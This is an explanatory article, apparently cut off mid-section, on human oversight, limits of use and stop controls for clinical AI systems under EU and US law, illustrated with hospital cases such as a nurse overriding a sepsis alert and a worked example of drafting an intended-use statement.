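# Human oversight and kill switches in medical AI: setting limits of use and responsibility for correct use

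## What human oversight, limits of use and a kill switch mean in medicine

Human oversight of medical AI means that people can understand, question, override and stop a clinical AI system while it is in use. A clinical AI system is software that uses AI and whose output informs or carries out a decision about a patient's care. Oversight is accompanied by limits of use, which specify the patients, inputs, settings and decisions for which nobody may use the system, and a stop control, or kill switch, which halts it. Each of these three safeguards is weak without the others. A nurse can recognise that a system is operating outside its limits only if someone has written them down, and recognising it helps the patient only if someone can then stop the system without doing new harm. How much each safeguard must do depends on whether the software produces a number, an image reading, text or an action.

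### Four kinds of clinical AI

A risk score estimates how likely an event is for a patient. Many US hospitals use one for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the software raises an alert when the estimate crosses a threshold. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes such an alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged sepsis. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse helping in the emergency department, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raised her blood pressure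 without adding volume. The alert may well have been right about the infection, but the treatment the protocol required was dangerous for this patient.

An image reader marks or classifies findings in scans, slides or photographs. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and possibly harmful care. A doctor who overrides it has to document the decision, reassure the patient and give a written reason for skipping the biopsy, and is liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right.

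A text drafter writes summaries, letters or replies to patients. The best-known example is the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, point out that generated discharge documents can be readable and coherent yet omit facts or contain invented ones. A reader who has only the draft cannot catch an omission, because nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing.

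An AI agent carries out steps by itself. In Utah, a chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor. Utah was the first US state to allow this, and its medical board wants the pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). State and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived those requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

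A wrong score, reading or draft usually reaches the patient through a person who acts on it, but an agent's error can reach the patient directly. This changes what an overseer needs to see. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, an interview-based study, lists the system's current state, the actions it has already taken, its intended next steps and the conditions for ending its run as information the overseer needs. Whether a system is an agent depends more on what it is connected to than on its underlying model. If the Henderson sepsis score had placed the order and started the pump itself, it would have been an agent, and Hart would have found the fluids already running.

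### Where the human stands

"Human in the loop" is the usual term for a person's role in overseeing medical AI. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* call the concept "widely endorsed but poorly defined". *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) makes it more precise by considering when staff see the output. In a silent trial, the system runs on live patient data but nobody giving care sees the output, so it can neither harm nor help patients. Once the output can affect care, there are three possible positions for the person.

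The most cautious form of human oversight is to approve every output before it has any effect. For example, a clinician assesses a deterioration alert before treating the patient, or edits a drafted reply before sending it. Poursoltan and colleagues observe that records of these approvals are hard to interpret, because a clinician who changes nothing in a draft may have found it accurate or may barely have looked at it. The second explanation is plausible because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence or one's own judgement should have led to its rejection. In *Who's really in the loop?*, Pakenham-Walsh (2026) excerpts a Lancet Viewpoint which argues that this kind of review often becomes cursory. The reviewer is also not always more accurate than the software. In one study of AI that extracted hospital quality measures from records, human error accounted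 for nearly half of the disagreements between the software and the people doing the same job.

A system can also act without prior approval while a person watches and can intervene, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". In a figure from AMIA, the AI acts independently while a human supervises and steps in if needed, which suggests that somebody is present at the time. Poursoltan and colleagues use a looser definition, in which staff review flagged or sampled cases shortly after the action. The difference can be decisive for the patient. A nurse who reviews cases the next morning can ring back a patient who had a poor automated phone call, but can only treat the consequences if a dialysis patient was given litres of fluid. Poursoltan and colleagues judge this arrangement by whether staff detect errors while correction is still possible.

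Auditing afterwards leaves the most to the machine. The system does the work at scale, people check the results later, and a clinician sees a case in time only if the system, a patient or another professional escalates it, meaning they hand it to the clinician for a decision. This may still take more human work than planned. Mount Sinai's cardiac catheterisation lab in New York uses an agent called Sofiya to phone patients before stenting procedures, and the lab's director credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Scientific American reports that Denash Forbes, a nurse at the hospital for 37 years, testified to the city council that nurses must still check Sofiya's work. Both statements can be true, but a hospital that counts the hours saved and not the hours spent checking does not know which form of oversight its staff are providing.

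Risk should determine the choice among the three. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* proposes audit after the fact for some administrative tasks and control beforehand for diagnosis and treatment. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, make finer distinctions for kidney care. An agent may monitor laboratory values, find missing tests and prepare draft notes on its own. It may propose a medication change or a specialist consultation, but a clinician must confirm. Only a clinician may start or stop drugs that suppress the immune system, or change a dialysis prescription in a way that affects circulation. They do not classify prescription renewals, but a renewal continues a treatment and is closer to a proposed medication change than to a search for missing tests, which helps explain why Utah's pilot met resistance. Poursoltan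 and colleagues add that medical AI need not progress towards more automation, and that for many uses it may always be right to require approval of every output.

People also exercise control outside bedside review. AMIA separates this clinical loop from three others: a design loop, in which clinicians and patients shape the tool; a governance loop, in which an institution decides which tools run where and on what evidence; and a learning loop, in which someone monitors performance and is responsible for updates. An agent with no clinician at the bedside should still have people in the other three loops.

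### Intended use, limits of use and the three parties

Intended use is the maker's statement of what the system is for, on which patients, by whom and in what setting (EU law says "intended purpose"). AMIA wants such information in a standard form like a drug label, with indications and contraindications. Intended use corresponds to the indications, and limits of use correspond to the contraindications. A label needs both because a general indication covers patients its writer didn't consider. For example, "adults in the emergency department" includes adults on dialysis. A limit of use for the Henderson alert might read, "Do not start the fluid protocol based on this alert in a patient with kidney failure." This limit restricts the decision that follows from the score without changing the score itself.

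Some limits can be built into the software. Thongprayoon and colleagues propose hard-coding a rule that stops an agent from prescribing potassium when the patient's level exceeds 5.5 milliequivalents per litre, so that the language model's output cannot override it. Unlike a written limit, a coded rule does not rely on a reader remembering it, but it fails if the potassium value in the record is out of date.

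Three parties deal with these statements. The maker is the company or hospital that develops the system and is responsible for its design. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or company that puts it to use in care. The user is the person who works with it, usually a clinician, though in Utah's renewals it is the patient. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, the EU's AI Act makes the maker mainly responsible for the product's safety and requires the deployer to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to a competent person. The clinician has a role under the Act only as that person, and is responsible for overseeing a system that others designed and installed.

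A hospital can be both the maker and the deployer of an AI system. Stanford Health Care and Mount Sinai have both brought AI development in-house, and Toro-Tobon notes that the risk scores in emergency departments are often local products that no regulator has examined. When there is no outside supplier to write the label, the hospital has to write its own. It also has decisions to make about systems it buys. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that a hospital body approve the intended use, the eligible population, the prohibited uses and a named clinical owner before anyone switches the system on, which gives the hospital a chance to set tighter limits than the maker's.

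### Overriding, pausing, stopping and withdrawing

People use "kill switch" for several acts that differ in reach and in who can perform them.

| Act | What ends | What carries on | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | One output for one patient | The system, for everyone | The user |
| Pause | Use for a time, for a patient, a ward or a site | The installation, ready to resume once someone has checked a stated condition | The clinician in charge or the deployer |
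| Stop at a site | Use at one hospital or clinic | Use everywhere else | The deployer |
| Withdrawal | Use by every deployer | Only the ways of working that replace the system | The maker, or a regulator that orders it |

Hart's refusal was an override, which Thongprayoon and colleagues define as interrupting, modifying or rejecting an agent's action. They want overrides to take as little effort as possible and to count as a normal part of the work. Hart's override protected one woman, but the same alert could have set off the same order for the next dialysis patient.

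Some decisions to stop using a device apply only to the hospital that makes them, as when UC Davis Health gave up the BioButton, a chest sensor that continuously tracks vital signs. The hospital introduced it in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Nurses found the alerts vague, and after about a year the hospital stopped using the device because, it said, the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

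A hospital whose staff can reject any single output may believe it has a kill switch when it has only an override. Atiku and colleagues therefore separate authority over one note from authority over recurring defects and over whether the system stays in use. They also ask that a worried clinician have a named person to report to, who has a duty to respond.

Stopping a medical AI system can also harm the patient. If someone stops software that adjusts a patient's oxygen flow, for example, the flow must still be set at some level. The safe state is the condition a system must reach when stopped so that stopping it does not harm the patient. The fallback is the manual or simpler automatic method that then takes over. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* treats the ability to proceed safely without the system as part of what oversight means. This is reasonable, because a clinician who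 cannot work without the system will hesitate to switch it off.

### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out what an overseer needs in a 2026 comment in the journal npj Digital Medicine. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their position that a clinician's involvement counts as oversight only if the clinician knows the system, has time to weigh its output, has the authority to dispute it and can intervene in practice. These conditions depend on one another, since ample time is of little use to a clinician who does not know how the system fails.

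Reviewers have to know the patient as well as the software, because nobody can check a summary without access to what it summarises. They also need time, which is easily lost even when it is formally granted. Atiku and colleagues, who analysed 64 Reddit threads from nursing and medical communities, suggest that employers may fill the hours AI is expected to save with extra work while staff still have to check its output. Only two of the threads made that prediction about AI, so it is a hypothesis for hospitals to test.

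Clinicians may have the authority to override a system under hospital policy but feel unable to use it on the ward. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* recounts that Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis, described following a sepsis alert against her own judgement because she felt she had to; the test came back negative. The medical centre replied that its sepsis protocols are recommended rather than required, and that nurses who override an algorithm face no discipline unless they blatantly breach standards of care. To intervene in practice, an overseer also needs a working control they can reach before the harm is done. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, accordingly pairs authority with the technical means to deactivate a system.

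Atiku and colleagues refine the scheme by assessing one reviewer against one checking task, since a doctor with ten minutes may be well equipped to check a referral letter but badly equipped to check a premature baby's discharge summary. They also argue that not every overseer needs the final say. Oversight can still work when a nurse cannot cancel an order but can reach a physician who will. The Henderson case ended in roughly this way, though the physician happened to be within earshot.

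An invented case shows all four conditions failing at once. A hospital requires a doctor to sign every AI-drafted discharge summary. The doctor on duty on Sunday did not treat these patients, cannot open the notes behind the drafts, and does not know that the software tends to omit medication changes. Thirty summaries are waiting. She may correct spelling, but any change of content needs approval from a consultant who is away until Monday. The software sends each draft to the patient's family doctor before it appears on her screen. If a drug missing from a summary then leads to harm, the record will show that a physician reviewed and approved the summary.

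The steps to prevent that outcome follow an order, since most depend on the result of an earlier one. The legal requirements come first, because they set the minimum and determine who must meet it. The maker can then write down the intended use and its limits, which allows maker and deployer to look for unintended harm, partly through a silent trial. The results show which errors human review has to catch and which it will miss. The stop control and the fallback must cover the ones it will miss. Maker, hospital and clinician can then divide responsibility for well-defined tasks. Release follows in stages, and monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use, against stopping thresholds set before the system is used on the first patient.

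## Finding out which legal requirements apply

Finding out which legal oversight duties apply to a clinical AI system means answering four questions: whether the software is a medical device, whether it is high-risk AI, who its maker and deployer are, and what each of them must do about oversight. These are best answered in order, because each answer affects the next, and separately for each use, because the same model can be a medical device in the emergency department and ordinary office software in billing. In the EU, the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 (MDR) and the AI Act of 2024 both apply. The US has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so oversight duties there depend mostly on whether the software is a medical device.

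### Medical device or ordinary software

Under the MDR, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Under both EU laws, the intended purpose depends on the maker's sales material as well as the manual, so a note-writing tool advertised as a diagnostic assistant is probably a device. The sepsis scores and the thyroid image reader described earlier are devices by this definition. An ambient scribe that only writes down what was said usually isn't, but it may become one if the maker adds suggested diagnoses.

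The MDR sorts devices into classes from I (lowest risk) to III. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For devices in class IIa and above, the maker needs a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the device before sale. Makers can certify most class I devices themselves.

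### High-risk or not

The AI Act's oversight rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. A clinical system can be high-risk as a product or because of a listed use. It is high-risk as a product if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside check before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that most AI-enabled devices need a check by a notified body and are therefore automatically high-risk.

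Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk whether or not the software is a medical device. One is the triage of emergency patients. Another is sorting people by sensitive attributes that a system infers from biometric data. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this second use can include medical software. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that the draft treats heart tracings, brain recordings and gait as biometric data. The draft gives the example of a system that films how patients walk and assigns them to early or advanced disease. It also classes as high-risk a tool that ranks patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically, but not appointment software or the transcription of emergency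 calls. The draft is not binding, but it indicates how regulators are likely to read the Act.

Adding a clinician's review does not take a listed use out of the high-risk class. According to Osborne Clarke, the draft treats oversight as a duty the maker has once a system is high-risk, so oversight cannot also exempt the system from that class. The Act exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, for instance because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. That exemption never covers a system that profiles people. EU data protection law counts the automated evaluation of someone's health as profiling, so few tools that rank patients could qualify.

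Amendments of July 2026 narrowed what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. An AI feature that only serves convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health. A feature that predicts when a scanner needs servicing might therefore no longer count. The change does not affect software that is itself the medical device, because the Act classes it as a product and the test for components does not apply.

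The AI Act's articles on oversight apply only to high-risk systems. A scribe that falls outside both laws can leave a drug out of a discharge summary, but the EU rules on high-risk AI do not require anyone to be able to switch it off. The hospital therefore has to set that requirement itself.

### Who is the maker and who is the deployer

The AI Act calls the maker the "provider", meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The "deployer" is whoever uses the system under their own authority, except for private purposes. Instead of "deployer", the MDR uses the term "user", which means any health professional or lay person who uses the device.

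*MDCG 2025-6* (European Commission, 2025), a set of questions and answers, addresses the mismatch. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national device authorities, adopted it jointly with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board in June 2025. According to GMP Publishing, it clarifies the distinction between deployer and user, among other points. A radiologist employed by a hospital is a user under the MDR, and the hospital is the deployer under the AI Act. A patient who buys a diagnostic app for use at home is a user, but nobody is the deployer. No organisation then has a duty to assign an overseer, so any oversight must come from the maker's design.

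A hospital becomes the provider of a system it bought if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it so. If a hospital connects a general-purpose chatbot to its patient records and has it recommend drug doses, it has probably taken on all the provider's duties, including those on designing for human oversight, even though it does not know how the model works. The original provider must then help with documentation, technical access and information on known failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The hospital should therefore read the terms of use before starting.

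Software that a hospital builds for its own patients is harder to classify. The MDR lets health institutions make and use devices in-house, under certain conditions, without a notified body. One can argue that such a device is not high-risk as a product because it needs no outside check, or that its risk class should determine whether it is. The hospital should get a written answer from its national authority. It should also check the listed uses, which do not depend on device law.

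### What Article 14 requires the maker to build

Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The maker builds some of these measures into the system and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, also lists five abilities that the assigned overseers must have "as appropriate and proportionate".

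Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. For a sepsis score, this means at least knowing which patients the maker tested it on and seeing when inputs are missing. A score calculated without a lactate result may look the same on the screen as one calculated with it, in which case a nurse can't monitor it adequately.

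The system must enable overseers to stay aware of **automation bias**. The Act places particular emphasis on systems that advise human decision-makers, as most clinical AI does. This is the hardest of the five requirements to test. A maker could try to meet it with a warning in the training slides, and overseers who know about the bias may still give in to it.

Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, given the interpretation tools available. A score of 0.8 could be a probability of sepsis, a rank among today's patients, or a number with no direct meaning, and each calls for a different response. Overseers must also be able to interpret the absence of an alert, which may mean that the patient is at low risk or that the system never received the data.

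**Disregarding the output.** In any particular situation, an overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The clause protects acts like Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids in Henderson. It covers more than rejecting advice, because "reverse" implies that an overseer can undo an effect. If an agent renews a prescription, for example, a doctor can cancel it until the patient takes the drug. If an action is irreversible, the ability to override it is useful only before it happens, which is a legal argument for requiring approval of such actions in advance.

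**Interrupting the system.** Overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't require a physical button or specify whether the halt must cover one patient, one ward or the whole hospital. A control that simply left a patient's oxygen flow at its last setting would not comply, because the halt must be in a safe state.

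Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. A system can satisfy the wording if its overseers are able to override it, even if they never do so when it is wrong. Testing is needed to find out whether reviewers catch errors, because Article 14 does not measure results.

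### The instructions for use and the hospital's duties

The abilities reach the hospital largely on paper. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the minimum content of the instructions that must accompany a high-risk system. They include:

- the intended purpose, and the level of accuracy that the maker tested and that the hospital can expect;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health;
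- where appropriate, performance for specific groups of patients, and specifications for the input data;
- the human oversight measures, including the technical ones that help people interpret the output;
- changes to the system that the maker planned in advance, and the maintenance it needs;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and read the logs.

The item on patient groups applies only "where appropriate", so a maker could argue that a general sepsis score does not need separate figures for dialysis patients. A hospital that treats many dialysis patients should ask for those figures before it signs.

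Once the hospital has the instructions, it must follow them. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Of the four conditions for meaningful oversight set out earlier, Article 26 explicitly covers knowledge and authority, and Article 14 covers the practical means to intervene. Neither article mentions the fourth condition, time. "Support" can be read to include it, and a hospital would do well to read it that way, because an overseer who has to sign thirty drafts in an hour can make little use of the other three.

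The hospital must monitor the system as the instructions describe. If it has reason to think that use in line with the instructions may endanger patients, it must suspend use, even if no one has been harmed, and inform both the supplier and the authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, the hospital must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell staff and their representatives before it introduces the system at work.

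The duty to inform patients is narrower, applying only to the uses listed in Annex III when the system makes decisions about people or helps to make them. Under the AI Act, a hospital must tell patients that AI is ranking them in the emergency department, but it need not tell them that AI is reading their scans if that system is high-risk only as a medical device.

### What device law already requires, and when the AI Act takes over

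The MDR does not expressly require human oversight. It requires makers to reduce the risk of use error, taking into account users' training and working environment, and to state contraindications and warnings in the instructions. A careful maker can treat automation bias as a use error under these rules. But the regulation does not list a power to override the software or a means of halting it. Accordingly, NSF's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a certification company's summary of the official guidance, counts human oversight among the requirements that the AI Act introduces.

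MDCG 2025-6 explains how makers can satisfy both laws without doing everything twice. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), the AI Act doesn't change a device's MDR class, and a maker may add the AI controls to its existing quality system, technical file and conformity assessment as long as these still fully cover both sets of requirements. The guidance is still useful on these points, but it predates the 2026 amendments and its dates are outdated.

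Two competing bills have since addressed how much of the AI Act will apply to medical devices. One is the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU's legislators agreed to on 7 May 2026. The other is the Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 to reform the device rules.

During the Omnibus negotiations, Parliament wanted to move medical devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only the classification rule and a few other provisions of the Act apply to products in that section, and Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) had asked for AI requirements to sit in device law to avoid overlapping duties. The final agreement moved machinery to Section B, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, but not medical devices. Makers of high-risk devices must therefore still comply with both the Act and device law, though they have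 more time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the Omnibus is officially known, cites late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance among the reasons for amending the Act.

The dates depend on how a system came to be high-risk.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Makers and deployers must act on their staff's AI literacy (since July 2026, only by supporting its development) |
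| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses in Annex III, including emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for medical devices and other products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if they were in use before the duties began |

The high-risk rules normally apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Osborne Clarke reports that the draft guidelines apply both classifications at once, so a device that is also a listed use must comply from the earlier date. Systems already on the market by their date (except those intended for public authorities) stay outside the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes their design. In 2029, a hospital could therefore be using an image reader that never had to meet Article 14 alongside a newer one that did. Buyers can require the five abilities for older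 systems too by writing them into the purchase contract.

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal or better protection. Article 14 seems unlikely to be among them while the MDR has no express provision on oversight. The December 2025 proposal goes further. Taylor Wessing explains that it would make device law the main framework and leave the AI Act only a limited role for medical devices. Parliament's public health committee has largely retained the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), from Germany's association of technical inspection bodies, TÜV-Verband, warns against taking devices out of the AI Act while attention is on that reform. Inspection bodies have an interest in more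 inspection and manufacturers in less, but the objection is a strong one where oversight is concerned. If device rules become the main framework, they will need an express oversight duty. Otherwise, the EU will have removed the only one before it applied to most devices. A manufacturer designing a product now should plan for Article 14, since a stop control is far cheaper to design in than to add later.

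### The American test: can the clinician check the reasoning?

US law also begins by asking whether the software is a device, but there a clinician's ability to review the output can take software out of device regulation altogether. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets all of four conditions:

- it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body;
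- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient;
- it enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how it applies these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. For the fourth condition, the agency looks for a plain account of the intended users and patients, the inputs, the logic, and the data and testing behind the recommendation. If a decision is so urgent that nobody could check the basis before acting, the software remains a device. An alarm for a condition such as sepsis is therefore normally a device, although Toro-Tobon noted that locally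 built scores often escape review.

The January revision loosened one rule. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation instead of a set of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Because this is enforcement discretion, the software may still legally be a device, and the FDA can change its policy without going to Congress.

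The test is weak because it depends on what the software is meant to make possible. A dosing aid that shows the patient's kidney function and the guideline it applied can pass, even though a doctor at the end of a night shift may accept the dose without reading either. If clinicians often accept wrong advice that they could have checked, the safeguard behind the exemption is less effective than the statute implies. The EU's draft guidelines avoid this problem for the listed uses because clinician review does not affect their classification.

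When software is a medical device, the FDA examines its safety and effectiveness and can set special controls for that type of device. The FDA has no general rule listing what a person overseeing the software must be able to do. Separate federal rules on health-record software have covered information about the models built into it.

Several states have filled part of the gap by requiring a human decision in particular situations. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that judgement. An Illinois law of August 2025 forbids AI to make independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy or to communicate therapeutically with clients, and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment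 plan that AI drafts. Texas lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell patients that they use it.

These laws specify who must decide, but none requires a stop control like Article 14's. A Texas doctor can comply by reviewing each record even if the clinic cannot stop a faulty system. States can also relax their rules, as Utah did for its prescription pilot. Complying with these laws does not by itself protect a clinician from a negligence claim.

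### A chest X-ray triage tool under both systems

Suppose a company sells software that analyses chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's list. A hospital buys it for all its chest X-rays, including those from the emergency department.

In the EU the tool is a medical device, because it analyses images to help diagnose a disease. It is at least class IIa, and probably higher, since a collapsed lung can become life-threatening if the image waits at the bottom of the list. A notified body must therefore assess the tool, and it is high-risk as a product. The exception for efficiency features doesn't apply, because it concerns components and this software is the whole device. The high-risk requirements apply to it from 2 August 2028.

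In the emergency department, the patient whose image the tool puts first will usually be treated first, so sorting images may count as triaging patients, although one can argue that the two are different. Osborne Clarke notes that the draft guidelines count reasonably foreseeable uses as part of the intended purpose unless the maker explicitly excludes them in its documentation, promotional material and terms of service. A company whose brochure promises faster emergency triage has therefore more or less classified its own product as high-risk. Unless it is willing to exclude that use in all of these materials, it should prepare to comply by 2 December 2027, and the hospital should prepare to inform patients.

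The company is the provider and the hospital the deployer. Applied to this tool, the five abilities become fairly specific:

- The radiologist needs to know which images the company tested, for example whether they included children or patients lying down, and to see when the software has failed to process an image.
- Training and screen design should counter the assumption that an unflagged image can wait.
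- The display must distinguish "no collapsed lung found" from "not analysed", and neither may look like "normal".
- The radiologist must be able to open any image at any time and to change its place in the list.
- Stopping the software must return the list to its usual order, including the images that it had already moved down.

In the US, the tool fails the first of the four conditions because it analyses a medical image, so it is a device even if the radiologist can easily check its result. Software that worked only from the radiologist's written findings would meet that condition but would still have to meet the other three. The FDA classifies tools like this tool as radiological computer-aided triage and notification software, which is in the middle of its three risk classes. A company normally obtains clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on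 the market.

The definition of this category requires a good deal of human oversight, although it never uses the word "oversight". The software may notify clinicians and help set priorities, but it may not remove a case from the reading queue or mark a spot on the original image. It runs in parallel with the standard of care, which remains the default for every case, so a radiologist still reads every X-ray and work can continue as usual if the software stops. If the company later adds a box around the suspected air leak, the product no longer fits the category and the company has to go back to the FDA.

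Of the three state laws, only the Texas one is likely to affect the hospital, and a radiologist who reads and signs every report already does most of what it requires. The larger difference between US and EU law is in what a hospital must do when the tool goes wrong. Within ten working days, a US hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer about any death the device may have caused, and tell the manufacturer about any serious injury it may have caused. US federal device law does not require the hospital to appoint an overseer or switch the tool off, but Article 26 will require hospitals in the EU to do both.

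## Writing the intended use and its limits

The wording of the intended use affects which laws apply to a system, what its maker has to prove, and when a hospital is using it outside its limits. The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), regards an inadequate statement as a potentially serious failure to meet device requirements. MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) divides the statement into four elements: what the software does and where it fits in the patient's care, on which patients, who uses it, and in what environment. The first element covers several separate decisions, so it is easier to draft the statement in seven parts:

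- the condition that the software detects, predicts, monitors or treats, and at which stage;
- the patients, by age, diagnosis and anything else that affects performance;
- the user, with the role, qualifications and training they need;
- the setting, meaning both the place of care and the computer systems around the software;
- the inputs, including the equipment that produces them;
- the output, including what appears when the software cannot produce a result;
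- the part the output plays in the decision, including what nobody may decide from it alone.

Without the seventh part, readers have to guess how far to trust the output. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* gives the example of software that checks heart tracings for signs of weak pumping. Its output is a prompt for a clinician to review the patient and, where appropriate, order a heart ultrasound. The output is not a diagnosis of heart failure, and nobody should start treatment based on it alone.

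### A vague statement and a precise one

Suppose a company has developed software that marks fractures on X-rays of the wrist. A vague statement of its intended use might be:

> AI-powered software that helps clinicians detect fractures on X-rays.

A precise statement for the same invented product is much longer:

> The software marks suspected fractures at the wrist end of the two forearm bones, in adults aged 18 to 80 who injured the wrist within the past seven days. Emergency doctors and nurse practitioners who have completed the maker's training use it in emergency departments where a radiologist reports every X-ray within 24 hours. The software needs a front view and a side view from one of the listed X-ray detectors. It shows "fracture suspected" with a mark on the image, "no fracture marked" or "not analysed". Users examine the patient and read the X-ray before they open the result.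 They should treat a mark as a reason to look again. They must not discharge a patient because the software marked nothing. They must not use it on a wrist with a cast or metal implant, or to look for fractures of the small wrist bones.

The two statements lead to different answers in ordinary cases.

| Situation | Vague statement | Precise statement |
|---|---|---|
| A seven-year-old has fallen off a swing | Use is allowed | Use is not allowed; growth plates, the cartilage near the ends of a child's bones, can look like fractures |
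| An adult has pain at the base of the thumb after a fall | Use is allowed | Use is not allowed; the likely fracture is of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, and often does not show on the first X-ray |
| The radiographer took only a front view | Use is allowed | The software must show "not analysed" |
| The software marks nothing and the waiting room is full | No guidance | The result is no reason to discharge the patient |

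A vague statement of intended use requires far more evidence than a narrow one, though a company may prefer it because it seems to open a larger market. If a maker does not fully define the patients, MHRA assumes the largest possible group and expects proof that the device is safe and effective for everyone in it. The fracture company would need data on skulls, hips and spines from infancy to old age. The agency prefers a narrow statement that the maker widens as evidence comes in.

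The agency also suggests asking whether the statement makes testable claims. "Helps clinicians detect fractures" would pass almost any test because it gives no level of performance. The NHS's *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices* advises makers that a purpose they cannot support with clinical evidence is probably unsuitable. The precise wrist statement therefore still needs a figure, such as the minimum share of fractures that the software finds.

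The MHRA's model statement of intended use describes software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The first draft covered all "patients with diabetes", although the training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. The improved version limits use to that group, to the earliest stage of the disease, to trained optometrists and to named scanners with particular operating systems. It specifies a sensitivity of at least 97% (the share of people with the disease whom the software flags) and a specificity of at least 88% (the share of people without it whom the software clears). But it gives the optometrist no instruction for a negative result. This omission is serious because the software is meant only for early disease, and a patient it clears could have a later stage.

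### Deriving limits from the validation data

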